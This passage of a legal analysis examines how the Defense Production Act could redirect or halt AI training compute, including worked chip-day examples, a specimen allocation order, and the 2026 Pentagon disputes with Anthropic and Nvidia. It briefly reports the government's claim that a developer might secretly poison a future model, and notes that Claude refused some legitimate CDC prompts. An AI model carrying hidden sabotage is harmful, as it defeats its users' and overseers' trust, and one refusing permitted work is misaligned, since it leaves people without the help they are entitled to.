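Emergency preparedness orders can set much shorter deadlines, as little as six hours if a hazard has already occurred or 12 if one is imminent. According to the Institute for Law & AI, guidance from the government's Defense Production Act Committee lists cyberattacks among the events that can justify priority orders. After an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, Homeland Security might therefore give a cloud provider six hours to answer a request for computing to help with the recovery. Electricity has its own rules. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that the Interior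 Department's new interim rule on energy orders keeps the 15- and 10-day deadlines but allows two days for certain emergency orders.

In some cases the company has to refuse. It must not accept an order that it cannot fill by the required date, or one that would interfere with certain rated orders it has already accepted:

| New order | Conflict with unrated work | Conflict with an accepted DO order | Conflict with an accepted DX order |
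|---|---|---|---|
| DO | Accept, and delay the unrated work | Reject the date | Reject the date |
| DX | Accept, and delay the unrated work | Accept, and delay the DO order | Reject the date |

A company that rejects a requested delivery date must offer the earliest one it can meet. A commercial customer's booking is never a sufficient reason to refuse, even if that customer booked first.

The regulation also lets a company refuse in five situations, provided that it does not discriminate among customers and Commerce has not directed otherwise:

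- The buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes or acquires the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Accepting would violate another Commerce order under the Act or related laws.

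The own-use exception could protect a developer that owns its cluster and trains only its own models there. A cloud provider could not rely on it, since renting out chips is its business. A developer that has rented out part of its cluster would be partly exposed, because it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. Suppose it rented out 5,000 of its 50,000 chips during that period and has since expanded to 100,000. It rented out 10% of its chips then, so it might now have to accept orders for up to 10,000.

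The same exception could cover a model that a developer uses only internally. It would not cover a model that anyone can pay to use, and selling early access to even a few customers would probably weaken the developer's claim to the exception.

### Rescheduling, suppliers and payment

After accepting an order, a company must arrange its work to meet the delivery date, but it has to disrupt other customers only if it cannot otherwise meet that date. A cloud provider with suitable idle chips in another building would use those first. If it has none, it must divert capacity from unrated work, even work already under way. When two accepted orders with the same rating conflict, the one due earlier takes priority. If both are due the same day, the one the company received first takes priority.

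A company that expects to miss a date must tell the customer immediately, explain why and give a new date. Either side can then ask for official help under *Special Priorities Assistance* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The applicant has to show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem without help. Commerce can also settle a conflict by issuing a directive, which can override even a DX order.

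Ratings pass down the supply chain. If the Pentagon places a rated order for a model service and the developer needs rented chips to provide it, the developer must generally send the cloud provider a rated order with the same symbol. A small order doesn't need a rating if the supplier can fill it on time without one.

A rated contract could move a developer up the queue for cloud capacity without doing the same at the chipmaker. The regulation lists computers that will not become part of the finished product among the items that companies cannot normally order with a rating, so a developer would need special permission to place a rated order for servers to run the Pentagon's model.

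The government pays for what it orders. A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. But the supplier can reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, and officials may decline to help a buyer who is seeking a price advantage or trying to avoid those terms. Baker reads the Act as never requiring a company to accept less than fair market value, though he says it is unclear how to set that value in an emergency.

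For computing, the government and the provider would probably argue over which unrated order is comparable. A provider might charge much less per hour for a three-year reservation than for 60 days at short notice, and it would want to treat the government as a short-term customer. It would also want to know how far the Act protects it from claims by the customers it displaces.

### Ordering something the company does not sell

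This works fairly smoothly when the government wants something that is already for sale. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand anything else.

Baker finds support for both answers in section 101. The statute refers to performance "under contracts or orders", which could mean only contracts that already exist. But it also lets the president "require acceptance", and Obama's 2012 order delegates a power to require both acceptance and priority performance. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the broad view, suggesting on their websites that companies must accept new contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. He objects that if Congress intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". He also thinks Congress should address liability more clearly before the government makes companies produce unfamiliar goods.

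The dispute is easier to assess if new contracts and new products are considered separately. On new contracts, the government has the much stronger argument. A power to require acceptance would do very little if it applied only to contracts a company had already accepted, and the regulation's deadlines were written on the assumption that companies will receive new orders.

The government would have a harder time ordering new products. It would rely on the word "capable" in section 101, which covers any person the president finds capable of performing an order, since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. A wartime law, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, gives this reading some support. It lets the president order products "of the type usually produced or capable of being produced" by a company, so "capable" in that law must cover more than the company's usual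 products. Under a section of the U.S. Code that comes from the Selective Service Act, a plant is capable of producing an article if it already does so or if the president determines that it "can be readily converted".

A company could use both comparisons in its own favor. Congress limited the first law to times when the country is at war or war is imminent, and it expressly addressed conversion in the second. Section 101 has no such limit and does not expressly address conversion. A court might hesitate to find the same power in a law that officials use every day in peacetime. Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine would also make a demand harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

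The company's best protection is section 700.13(c)(2) of Commerce's regulations, which lets the company reject an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". An ordinary rated order from the Pentagon does not remove that right. Commerce would have to direct the company to accept. Commerce can waive its own exception, but only within the powers Congress gave it, so a court might have to decide whether the statute allows such a direction.

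The COVID-19 pandemic showed that companies can switch products quickly, but it is weak evidence that the government could have forced an unwilling company to do so. General Motors and Ford helped make ventilators, which neither ordinarily produced, but they worked in partnership with medical manufacturers. Merck made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. Baker concludes that officials and companies seem to have worked these problems out case by case.

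For AI, much would depend on how each side described the product. Extra capacity on a model the developer already sells is clearly an existing service. So is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular customer, if the developer already offers it. It is less clear whether installing a model on a classified network counts as an existing service if the developer has only run the model on its own servers. There is also a dispute over whether a model without its usual restrictions on use is a new product, a question that became important when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

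A demand for a new model built to the government's specifications would be the hardest to justify. Few developers sell models made to order, and nobody can be sure in advance that a training run will produce a particular capability by a particular date. A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, so officials would do better to order a fixed amount of training or engineering work than a particular result.

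### Redirecting a cluster: a worked example

Suppose a developer has rented a 100,000-chip cluster from a cloud provider for a 90-day training run. The Pentagon sends the provider a DO order for 40,000 chips for the first 60 days, to run simulations for a missile defense program. The provider has no other suitable chips, so it takes 40% of the cluster away from the developer for those 60 days.

1. The run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days.
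2. During the first 60 days the developer has 60,000 chips and completes 3.6 million chip-days.
3. The other 5.4 million chip-days take 54 days on the full cluster.
4. The run ends on day 114, which is 24 days late.

The government has used 40,000 chips for 1,440 hours, or 57.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it pays about $115 million.

The calculation assumes that training slows in proportion to the chips lost and that the developer can keep the cluster for another 24 days. If another customer has booked the cluster from day 91, the delay could be much longer. If the developer can rent 40,000 chips elsewhere and use them efficiently, there may be almost no delay.

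On these assumptions, each day of delay costs the government one day's rent for the whole cluster, or $4.8 million. Taking all 100,000 chips for 24 days would cause the same delay at the same price. A one-year delay would cost about $1.75 billion and require a defense use for 876 million chip-hours. The developer gets its chips back as soon as the order ends. A priority order can therefore delay a run only while the government keeps buying the capacity and has defense work for it.

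It is also a poor way to target a particular run. The regulation requires the provider to put rated work first but does not specify which unrated customer should wait. If the provider had three large customers, it could take all 40,000 chips from one of them or some from each. The provider also has 15 working days, normally three weeks, to answer a DO order. A run that takes 29 days, as in the earlier example at Biden's reporting threshold, could be almost three-quarters finished by then.

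The Institute for Law & AI has considered a more direct use of the power, in which the government would order developers that did not meet certain licensing requirements to prioritize work other than potentially dangerous frontier models. The Institute calls this kind of use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, noting that officials used priority orders during the pandemic to stimulate production rather than prevent it. The developer would also need an actual order to fill. Without one, officials could use only an allocation order, the kind Commerce used in August 2026 to restrict exports of battery and tungsten scrap (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026).

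### Where orders go wrong

Some orders would fail because they were too vague. A request for "enough frontier computing for urgent defense work" has no delivery date, and the provider cannot tell whether it can fill the order. A usable order would give the number and type of chips, the speed of the network between them, the security requirements, the start and end dates, and the program symbol. An order can also be too specific. If its specifications fit only the cluster that one developer is using, and the defense program does not need those specifications, the provider has reason to suspect that the order is meant to interfere with that developer.

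The lack of a real defense need is a more serious defect. Nobody may use a rated order to get more than they need, or to get it earlier than they need it. A program that can use only 10,000 chips cannot order 40,000, and one whose software will not be ready until October cannot demand the chips in August. A provider that doubts an order can ask Commerce to check whether it is valid and urgent. If the Pentagon paid for 40,000 chips and left most of them idle, the provider's usage records would be good evidence that the order broke the rules.

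The government could also order computing capacity from a company that does not control it. A developer that rents its cluster and sells only access to models could reply that it does not supply raw computing. The order should go to the cloud provider instead.

Even the right provider may have already promised the chips to another rated customer. If a developer had properly rented them under a DO order to serve the Pentagon, a second DO order could not displace that work, but a DX order could. The developer could not use the rating to protect its commercial training, because a rating covers only what the company needs to fill the government's order. When a company combines rated and unrated quantities in one purchase, it must identify them separately, and only the rated part gets priority.

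The chips may also be abroad, where American priority ratings have no legal authority. The Pentagon has arrangements with 16 countries, including Britain, Japan, Norway and South Korea, that let it request priority delivery from companies there. The regulation's list of these countries includes no Gulf state, so the Pentagon would probably have to negotiate like any other customer for time on a cluster in the United Arab Emirates.

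## The 2026 threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to allow two military uses of its AI model, Claude. Nine months later the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over who should run the company. The government issued no order in either case.

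### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed.

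In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all of the department's AI contracts. According to Rozenshtein, they had 180 days to do it.

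Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

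The Pentagon's main reason was that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Michael later said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for the company's answer. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials were also unhappy because they believed Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software company it works with, about Claude's use in the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that Anthropic had done so.

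Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, made a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic had less control than this suggests. Judge Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It could object afterward, or decline to supply the next version. The Pentagon therefore had less reason to worry about Anthropic interrupting an operation than about future models and uses that a model might refuse because of its training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some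 prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

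The Pentagon had few ready substitutes for Claude. Axios reported that it was the only AI model the military was using for its most sensitive work. "We need them and we need them now", a defense official said before the meeting.

On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but he did not invoke the Act.

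In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one earlier public use of the government's powers to exclude risky suppliers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They also noted that OpenAI announced its own classified contract the day after Hegseth's announcement, with stated red lines much like Anthropic's. The resemblance may be superficial, because OpenAI's limits may depend on existing law and Pentagon policies, which the government can change, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

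### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the measures | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
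| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

The California case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a chance to respond before punishing it. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from other companies.

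By contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

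The judges applied different statutes, but they also viewed the facts differently. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin saw no evidence for this beyond the company's stubbornness in negotiations. The Washington majority thought the fear reasonable and left the judgment to Hegseth.

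The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither case required a court to decide what the Defense Production Act allows.

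### Demanding the same model without the limits

Hegseth's threat could have meant two things. Lin describes a demand for Anthropic's services without the usage restrictions, which would leave the model unchanged. The senior official who spoke to Axios wanted to make Anthropic adapt the model, "without any safeguards". Rozenshtein analyzes the two demands separately because the government has a much stronger legal case for the first.

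For the first demand, the government would argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract allows, because changing the terms of sale doesn't change its weights or capabilities. Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual would support this argument, even though the government lost in that court.

Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service it sells, and that it sells Claude to no one without them. Commerce's regulations would help, since they let a company refuse a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. The government could reply that Anthropic has no fixed terms for the military, because its Pentagon policy was already looser than its commercial one and the company had just offered to loosen it further. But the Pentagon policy had banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare from the start, so those bans look like regular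 terms. Anthropic would probably have the stronger argument against an ordinary rated order, unless Commerce overrode the regular-terms exception.

The government could also invoke the allocation power, arguing that the "conditions" the president may attach to an allocation include freedom from the supplier's usage policy. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government, though he also quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". Anthropic's best reply would be that allocation means deciding who gets a scarce resource, as it did with copper in the Korean War. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to rewrite the seller's terms, which is a different use of the power even if the Act's wording could be read to cover it.

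According to Axios, a defense consultant also suggested that the Act speeds up commercial products, whereas Anthropic was supplying custom software for sensitive government work. This argument seems weak. Section 101 is not limited to commercial products, and the government can more easily call Claude Gov an existing product because Anthropic already supplied it.

The Pentagon might have gained less from winning this demand than it appears, because the military already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not monitor or disable. An order would still have removed the risk of breaking the contract and could have secured access to later versions. But if Claude's training made it refuse a task, new contract terms would not change that.

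### Demanding a retrained model

To remove such refusals, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to change the model. If the president designated frontier AI as a critical technology, the government could argue that retraining Claude is a service under the Act's definitions. It could also argue that Anthropic already tailors models to the government's needs, as it did with Claude Gov, and that removing the refusals would be the same kind of work.

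Anthropic would argue that a Claude without its safeguards is a new product, and that Congress never clearly authorized officials to order new products from an unwilling company. The first claim has technical support. According to Lin, Anthropic cannot update Claude as it would ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Making a version for a willing customer is also weak evidence that Anthropic offers the version the Pentagon wanted, because the company has never sold one without those two limits.

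The major questions doctrine would matter more here too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that Chief Justice Roberts saw no exception to the doctrine for national security laws, and treated a lack of historical precedent as a sign that the president had gone too far. Only three justices joined that part of the reasoning, so it does not bind lower courts. The Defense Production Act is also a more natural source of power over industry than the emergency statute was over taxes, because Congress wrote it to let presidents give companies orders. Still, the government would need to explain why nobody had used the 1950 law this way before.

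The closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, including by writing special software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused to issue such an order, concluding that the government wanted an authority "that Congress chose not to confer".

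Like Apple, Anthropic objected to building something that would defeat a protection it had deliberately put in its product. But the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas section 101 expressly lets the president require companies to perform work. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have a stronger basis against Anthropic than it had against Apple, though judges might still balk. The Apple cases are therefore most useful to Anthropic as evidence of judicial reluctance, but they don't settle how far section 101 goes.

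Under the Defense Production Act and its regulations, the government had a respectable case for demanding that Anthropic supply Claude on new contract terms, but a poor one for demanding that it retrain the model. Anthropic might also argue in court that training choices are protected speech, a claim that would apply much more naturally to forced retraining than to a change in contract terms.

### Can a supplier be both a risk and essential?

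Critics saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. An order under the Act would imply that Claude was vital to national defense, while the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger. Endrias and Rozenshtein called this "whiplash", and Lin cited the threat to use the Act as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

A supplier can be both essential and risky. An air force that depends on a single engine maker has more reason to worry about that company's reliability than one with five to choose from. If Hegseth's complaint was that Anthropic might refuse a lawful use at a bad moment, he could sensibly have tried either to compel its cooperation or to replace it. The six-month transition is consistent with this, because the military could not replace Claude immediately. Endrias and Rozenshtein themselves accept that a supplier that can restrict uses during operations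 creates a single point of failure.

The contradiction is more serious if the danger is secret sabotage, as the government argued in court. An official who thought Anthropic might poison its next model would be unlikely to order it to train one. Ordering continued access to a version the Pentagon had already tested would make more sense, but even that fits badly with the government's account. Its lawyers told Judge Lin that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and she took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on February 27. An order under the Act could have forced Anthropic to accept those terms, but it would not have removed the sabotage risk the government alleged.

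Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic as though they trusted it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft, saying they were "very close here". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. These facts hurt the government in California but did not prevent it from winning in Washington, so a company facing a similar pair of threats cannot count on the contradiction to defeat a designation.

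### The Nvidia report

The demand in the Nvidia episode was even further from the Act's text. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026 after a personal scandal, and returned 11 days later. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and others had discussed whether threatening to use the Act could help persuade the board to take Huang back. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" and that none of its senior leaders had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

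The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's executives, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. Section 101 also excludes employment contracts. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would reduce the company's potential profits.

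This power is narrower than the official implied. The Pentagon could place rated orders only for chips its programs needed, and only at ordinary prices. Nvidia would lose money mainly if the work displaced more profitable sales or customers went elsewhere because of delays. Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, where American ratings have no legal force. Officials could more easily tell Nvidia which customers to supply first than change what the factories make.

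An order issued because the board would not rehire Huang would have been very hard to defend. The government would have needed a defense program that required those chips on those dates, and the timing would have suggested another motive.

There is also no public evidence that anyone made the threat to Nvidia's board. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors to bring Huang back, and Vice President JD Vance helped get them assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat. Those efforts could explain the board's reversal even if the Act played no part.

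### What a threat can achieve

A threat is easier to make than an order because it has no formal requirements to meet. Hegseth did not have to say which part of the Act he meant to use, or whether he wanted new terms or a new model. Until he issued an order, Anthropic had nothing specific to challenge under the Act.

Willful violations can carry criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to respond to a formal order by complying under protest and asking a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Because the legal outcome is uncertain, a company might prefer to settle. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker had made the same point about the Act generally, that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations because both sides know officials have the power.

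The threat to use the Defense Production Act did not work on Anthropic, and the procedure may help explain why. If the Pentagon had sent an ordinary DO order when the deadline passed on February 27, Anthropic would have had 15 working days, until March 20, to answer it. The Pentagon could have placed that order itself, but only Commerce could have overridden Anthropic's grounds for refusal, and only Commerce or the president could have made an allocation. The designation was a more immediate threat because Hegseth could announce it alone and it could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue.

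The dispute may have influenced other developers, but it is hard to attribute their cooperation to the Act. Rozenshtein wrote the day after the ultimatum that other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. OpenAI's classified contract came after both the threat and the designation, and the designation probably influenced a competitor more.

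The threat also hurt the government by giving Anthropic evidence that officials considered its technology indispensable, which Lin used against them. If officials had threatened Nvidia's board, a later order for chips would have raised the same suspicion about their motives, even if the military needed the chips.

The government did not follow its threats with an order, so no judge has decided whether a usage policy is part of the product, whether the president's "conditions" can override such a policy, or whether retraining is a service the government can compel. The easiest order to defend would have required Anthropic to keep supplying the existing Claude on its existing terms while the Pentagon found a replacement. Amodei had already offered to help with that transition.

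## Ordering a training run to stop

To halt a training run completely, officials would probably have to use the president's power to allocate resources. A rated order takes chips from a run only while the government has work for them and pays for it, but the wording of the allocation power includes no such limit. In the U.S. Code as amended through 2026, section 101(a)(2) lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

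The government would have a reasonable case for stopping a run if a defense program needed the same chips, and a much weaker one if officials thought the model was dangerous but didn't need the chips.

### What Commerce's rules allow

Section 101 does not mention stopping anything, but Commerce's regulations do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the present standards for allocation. The text in force on July 20, 2026, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provides for three types of order:

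- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to follow.
- A directive makes a company do something or refrain from doing it.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a resource that may go to a particular use that promotes the national defense.

In the regulation's examples, Commerce can use a directive to tell a company to "stop or reduce production of an item". It can also forbid a particular use of a material, service or facility, or have the company put the resource to a different use.

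To stop a training run, Commerce would do better to prohibit the use of the data center than to order the developer to stop production. A data center is plainly a facility, whereas a developer could dispute whether a half-trained model is an "item". A set-aside covering the whole cluster would have the same effect without mentioning training. An allotment fits badly because it caps a use that serves national defense, which a commercial training run does not.

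These examples show how Commerce reads the word "allocate", but a court could read it differently, since a department cannot give itself more power than Congress gave the president.

An allocation order is harder to refuse than a rated order because the company does not get 15 working days to answer or a list of grounds for rejection. If it cannot comply fully, it must tell Commerce immediately, confirm any spoken notice in writing within one working day, and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

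In return, Commerce has to do more work beforehand. It may allocate only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or if using them would severely disrupt the ordinary economy for a long time. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers, and it may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. It also has to write a plan that covers:

- the written finding that the program promotes the national defense
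- the events that made an allocation necessary, and what it is meant to achieve
- the resources and suppliers affected
- the quantities, the treatment of existing orders, and the start and end dates
- the effect on the civilian market, and any steps to soften it

### The findings in section 101(b)

For some orders the president must also find a shortage. Section 101(b) bars the government from controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the president finds two things:

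- The material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense".
- Defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without dislocating normal civilian distribution so much that it creates "appreciable hardship".

The second finding concerns the hardship that would occur without the allocation, for example if defense buyers took what they needed through rated orders and left civilian customers to compete for the rest. The president has to conclude that rationing would be less disruptive.

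An order about one cluster might not need these findings, because it does not control the general distribution of anything, but an order barring every cloud provider from renting more than 50,000 chips to one customer probably would need them.

The government could also argue that section 101(b) does not apply to cloud computing because it covers only a "material". In 1991 Congress added services to the allocation power but did not change the word "material" in section 101(b). The same law put "materials, services, and facilities" into the separate findings for energy, so the omission looks deliberate. A developer would reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use. The developer could also cite President Trump's 2020 order on medical supplies, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023), which referred to controlling such materials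 "(including applicable services)" in the civilian market.

The findings fit some resources much better than others:

| Resource | Is it a "material"? | Could it be scarce? | Would stopping a run free it for defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, if suppliers have sold out | Yes |
| Electricity | Probably | Yes, within a region | Yes, if the grid can deliver it where it is needed |
| Computing services | Disputed | Yes, especially large connected clusters | Yes, if the defense program can use the cluster |
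| A model | Doubtful | Hardly, because copies cost almost nothing | No |

Section 106 of the Act designates energy as a strategic and critical material, but the designation gives the president no new authority to allocate electricity. To allocate it, the government would have to rely on the general power in section 101(a), which it used for electricity in 1951.

A model is the worst fit, because there is nothing to distribute until the developer finishes training it, and stopping the work would not give the military more of it.

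The findings need not take long to write. In March 2020, Trump used one sentence to find that masks, ventilators and all other health resources needed against COVID-19 "meet the criteria specified in section 101(b)", and he gave no figures. But hospitals were visibly running out of masks, and a court would probably want more evidence if the president declared chips scarce before any agency had tried to buy them. For an order from Commerce, the Secretary makes the findings in writing and sends them to the president through the president's national security and homeland security advisers.

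Even if section 101(b) does not apply, Commerce's rule still requires a shortage or a severe disruption, and calling a cluster a "service" does not remove that requirement. Commerce could change the rule, normally after asking for public comment. The president could also issue the order himself and argue that the rule binds only the department, but that would invite a dispute over why he bypassed the safeguards Congress told his departments to write.

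### A specimen order

Suppose that Congress extends the Act and that in February 2027 attackers exploit flaws in the software that runs part of the power grid. Utilities need to check their own software quickly, and they expect to need about 100,000 chips for 60 days. A cloud provider has a cluster of that size, and a developer is about to start a 90-day training run on it. In outline, Commerce's order might read:

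1. **Recipient.** The cloud provider that operates the cluster, with a copy to the developer.
2. **Authority.** Section 101(a)(2) of the Act, Executive Order 13603 and 15 C.F.R. part 700.
3. **Program.** Finding and repairing flaws in power-grid software. The Secretary of Homeland Security determined on February 22, 2027 that this program is necessary to promote the national defense.
4. **Shortage.** Utilities and their contractors will place rated orders for up to 100,000 chips, many at a few hours' notice. Suppliers cannot meet this demand through rated orders alone.
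5. **Set-aside.** From March 1 through April 29, 2027, the provider shall reserve the cluster for rated orders under the program.
6. **Directive.** The provider shall suspend unrated training on the reserved chips by 6:00 p.m. on March 1, after giving the developer time to save its work.
7. **Other orders.** This order takes precedence over unrated contracts, whenever signed. It does not delay rated orders that the provider has already accepted.
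8. **Release.** Commerce shall review demand every 14 days and release capacity that the program does not need.
9. **Certification.** "This is an allocation order certified for national defense use." The provider is required to comply with part 700. Signed by an authorized Commerce official.

The government gives up very little by letting the developer save its work, as item 6 does. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume training. A developer with a recent checkpoint would lose time on the run but not the computing it had already paid for.

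The defense purpose is the strongest element, because the statutory definition of national defense includes restoring critical infrastructure and the appropriate secretary has made the finding. Commerce would still need a basis for the number of chips, so it would want written estimates from the utilities before signing.

The shortage is much harder to establish. The work of checking software divides easily into separate jobs, so utilities don't need all their chips in one place. If five providers each have a cluster of 100,000 chips, an equitable order would take 20,000 from each. A developer using one of those clusters would keep 80% of its capacity for 60 days and complete the equivalent of 48 full days of training. The remaining 42 days of work would finish on day 102, so the order would delay the run by 12 days but not stop it.

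Commerce could try to justify taking one whole cluster by describing a job that needs 100,000 connected chips. But a buyer with one such job could place an ordinary rated order, which would make the allocation unnecessary. An allocation that completely stops a run is therefore easiest to defend in a severe national shortage, when many defense users together need nearly everything suppliers have. In the example, the utilities would have to need close to 500,000 chips, and all five runs would stop.

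The shortage has to justify the conditions too. Item 6 stops training only on chips that the program has reserved. If it also barred the developer from training the model on another cluster, or on reserved chips that no utility was using, that condition would have nothing to do with repairing the grid.

The Supreme Court's decision in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) supports this distinction. Officials had temporarily cut off a fuel-oil dealer's supplies because the dealer had broken rationing rules. The wartime statute used nearly the same language about conditions as section 101. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that officials could keep scarce oil from a dealer who distributed it badly. It also noted that cutting off supplies for reasons unrelated to distributing oil would raise very different questions.

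Commerce's rule requires an order to give calendar dates, so an order could not stop a training run "until the developer shows that the model is safe." Commerce can change an order later, but each extension would need its own evidence of continuing demand.

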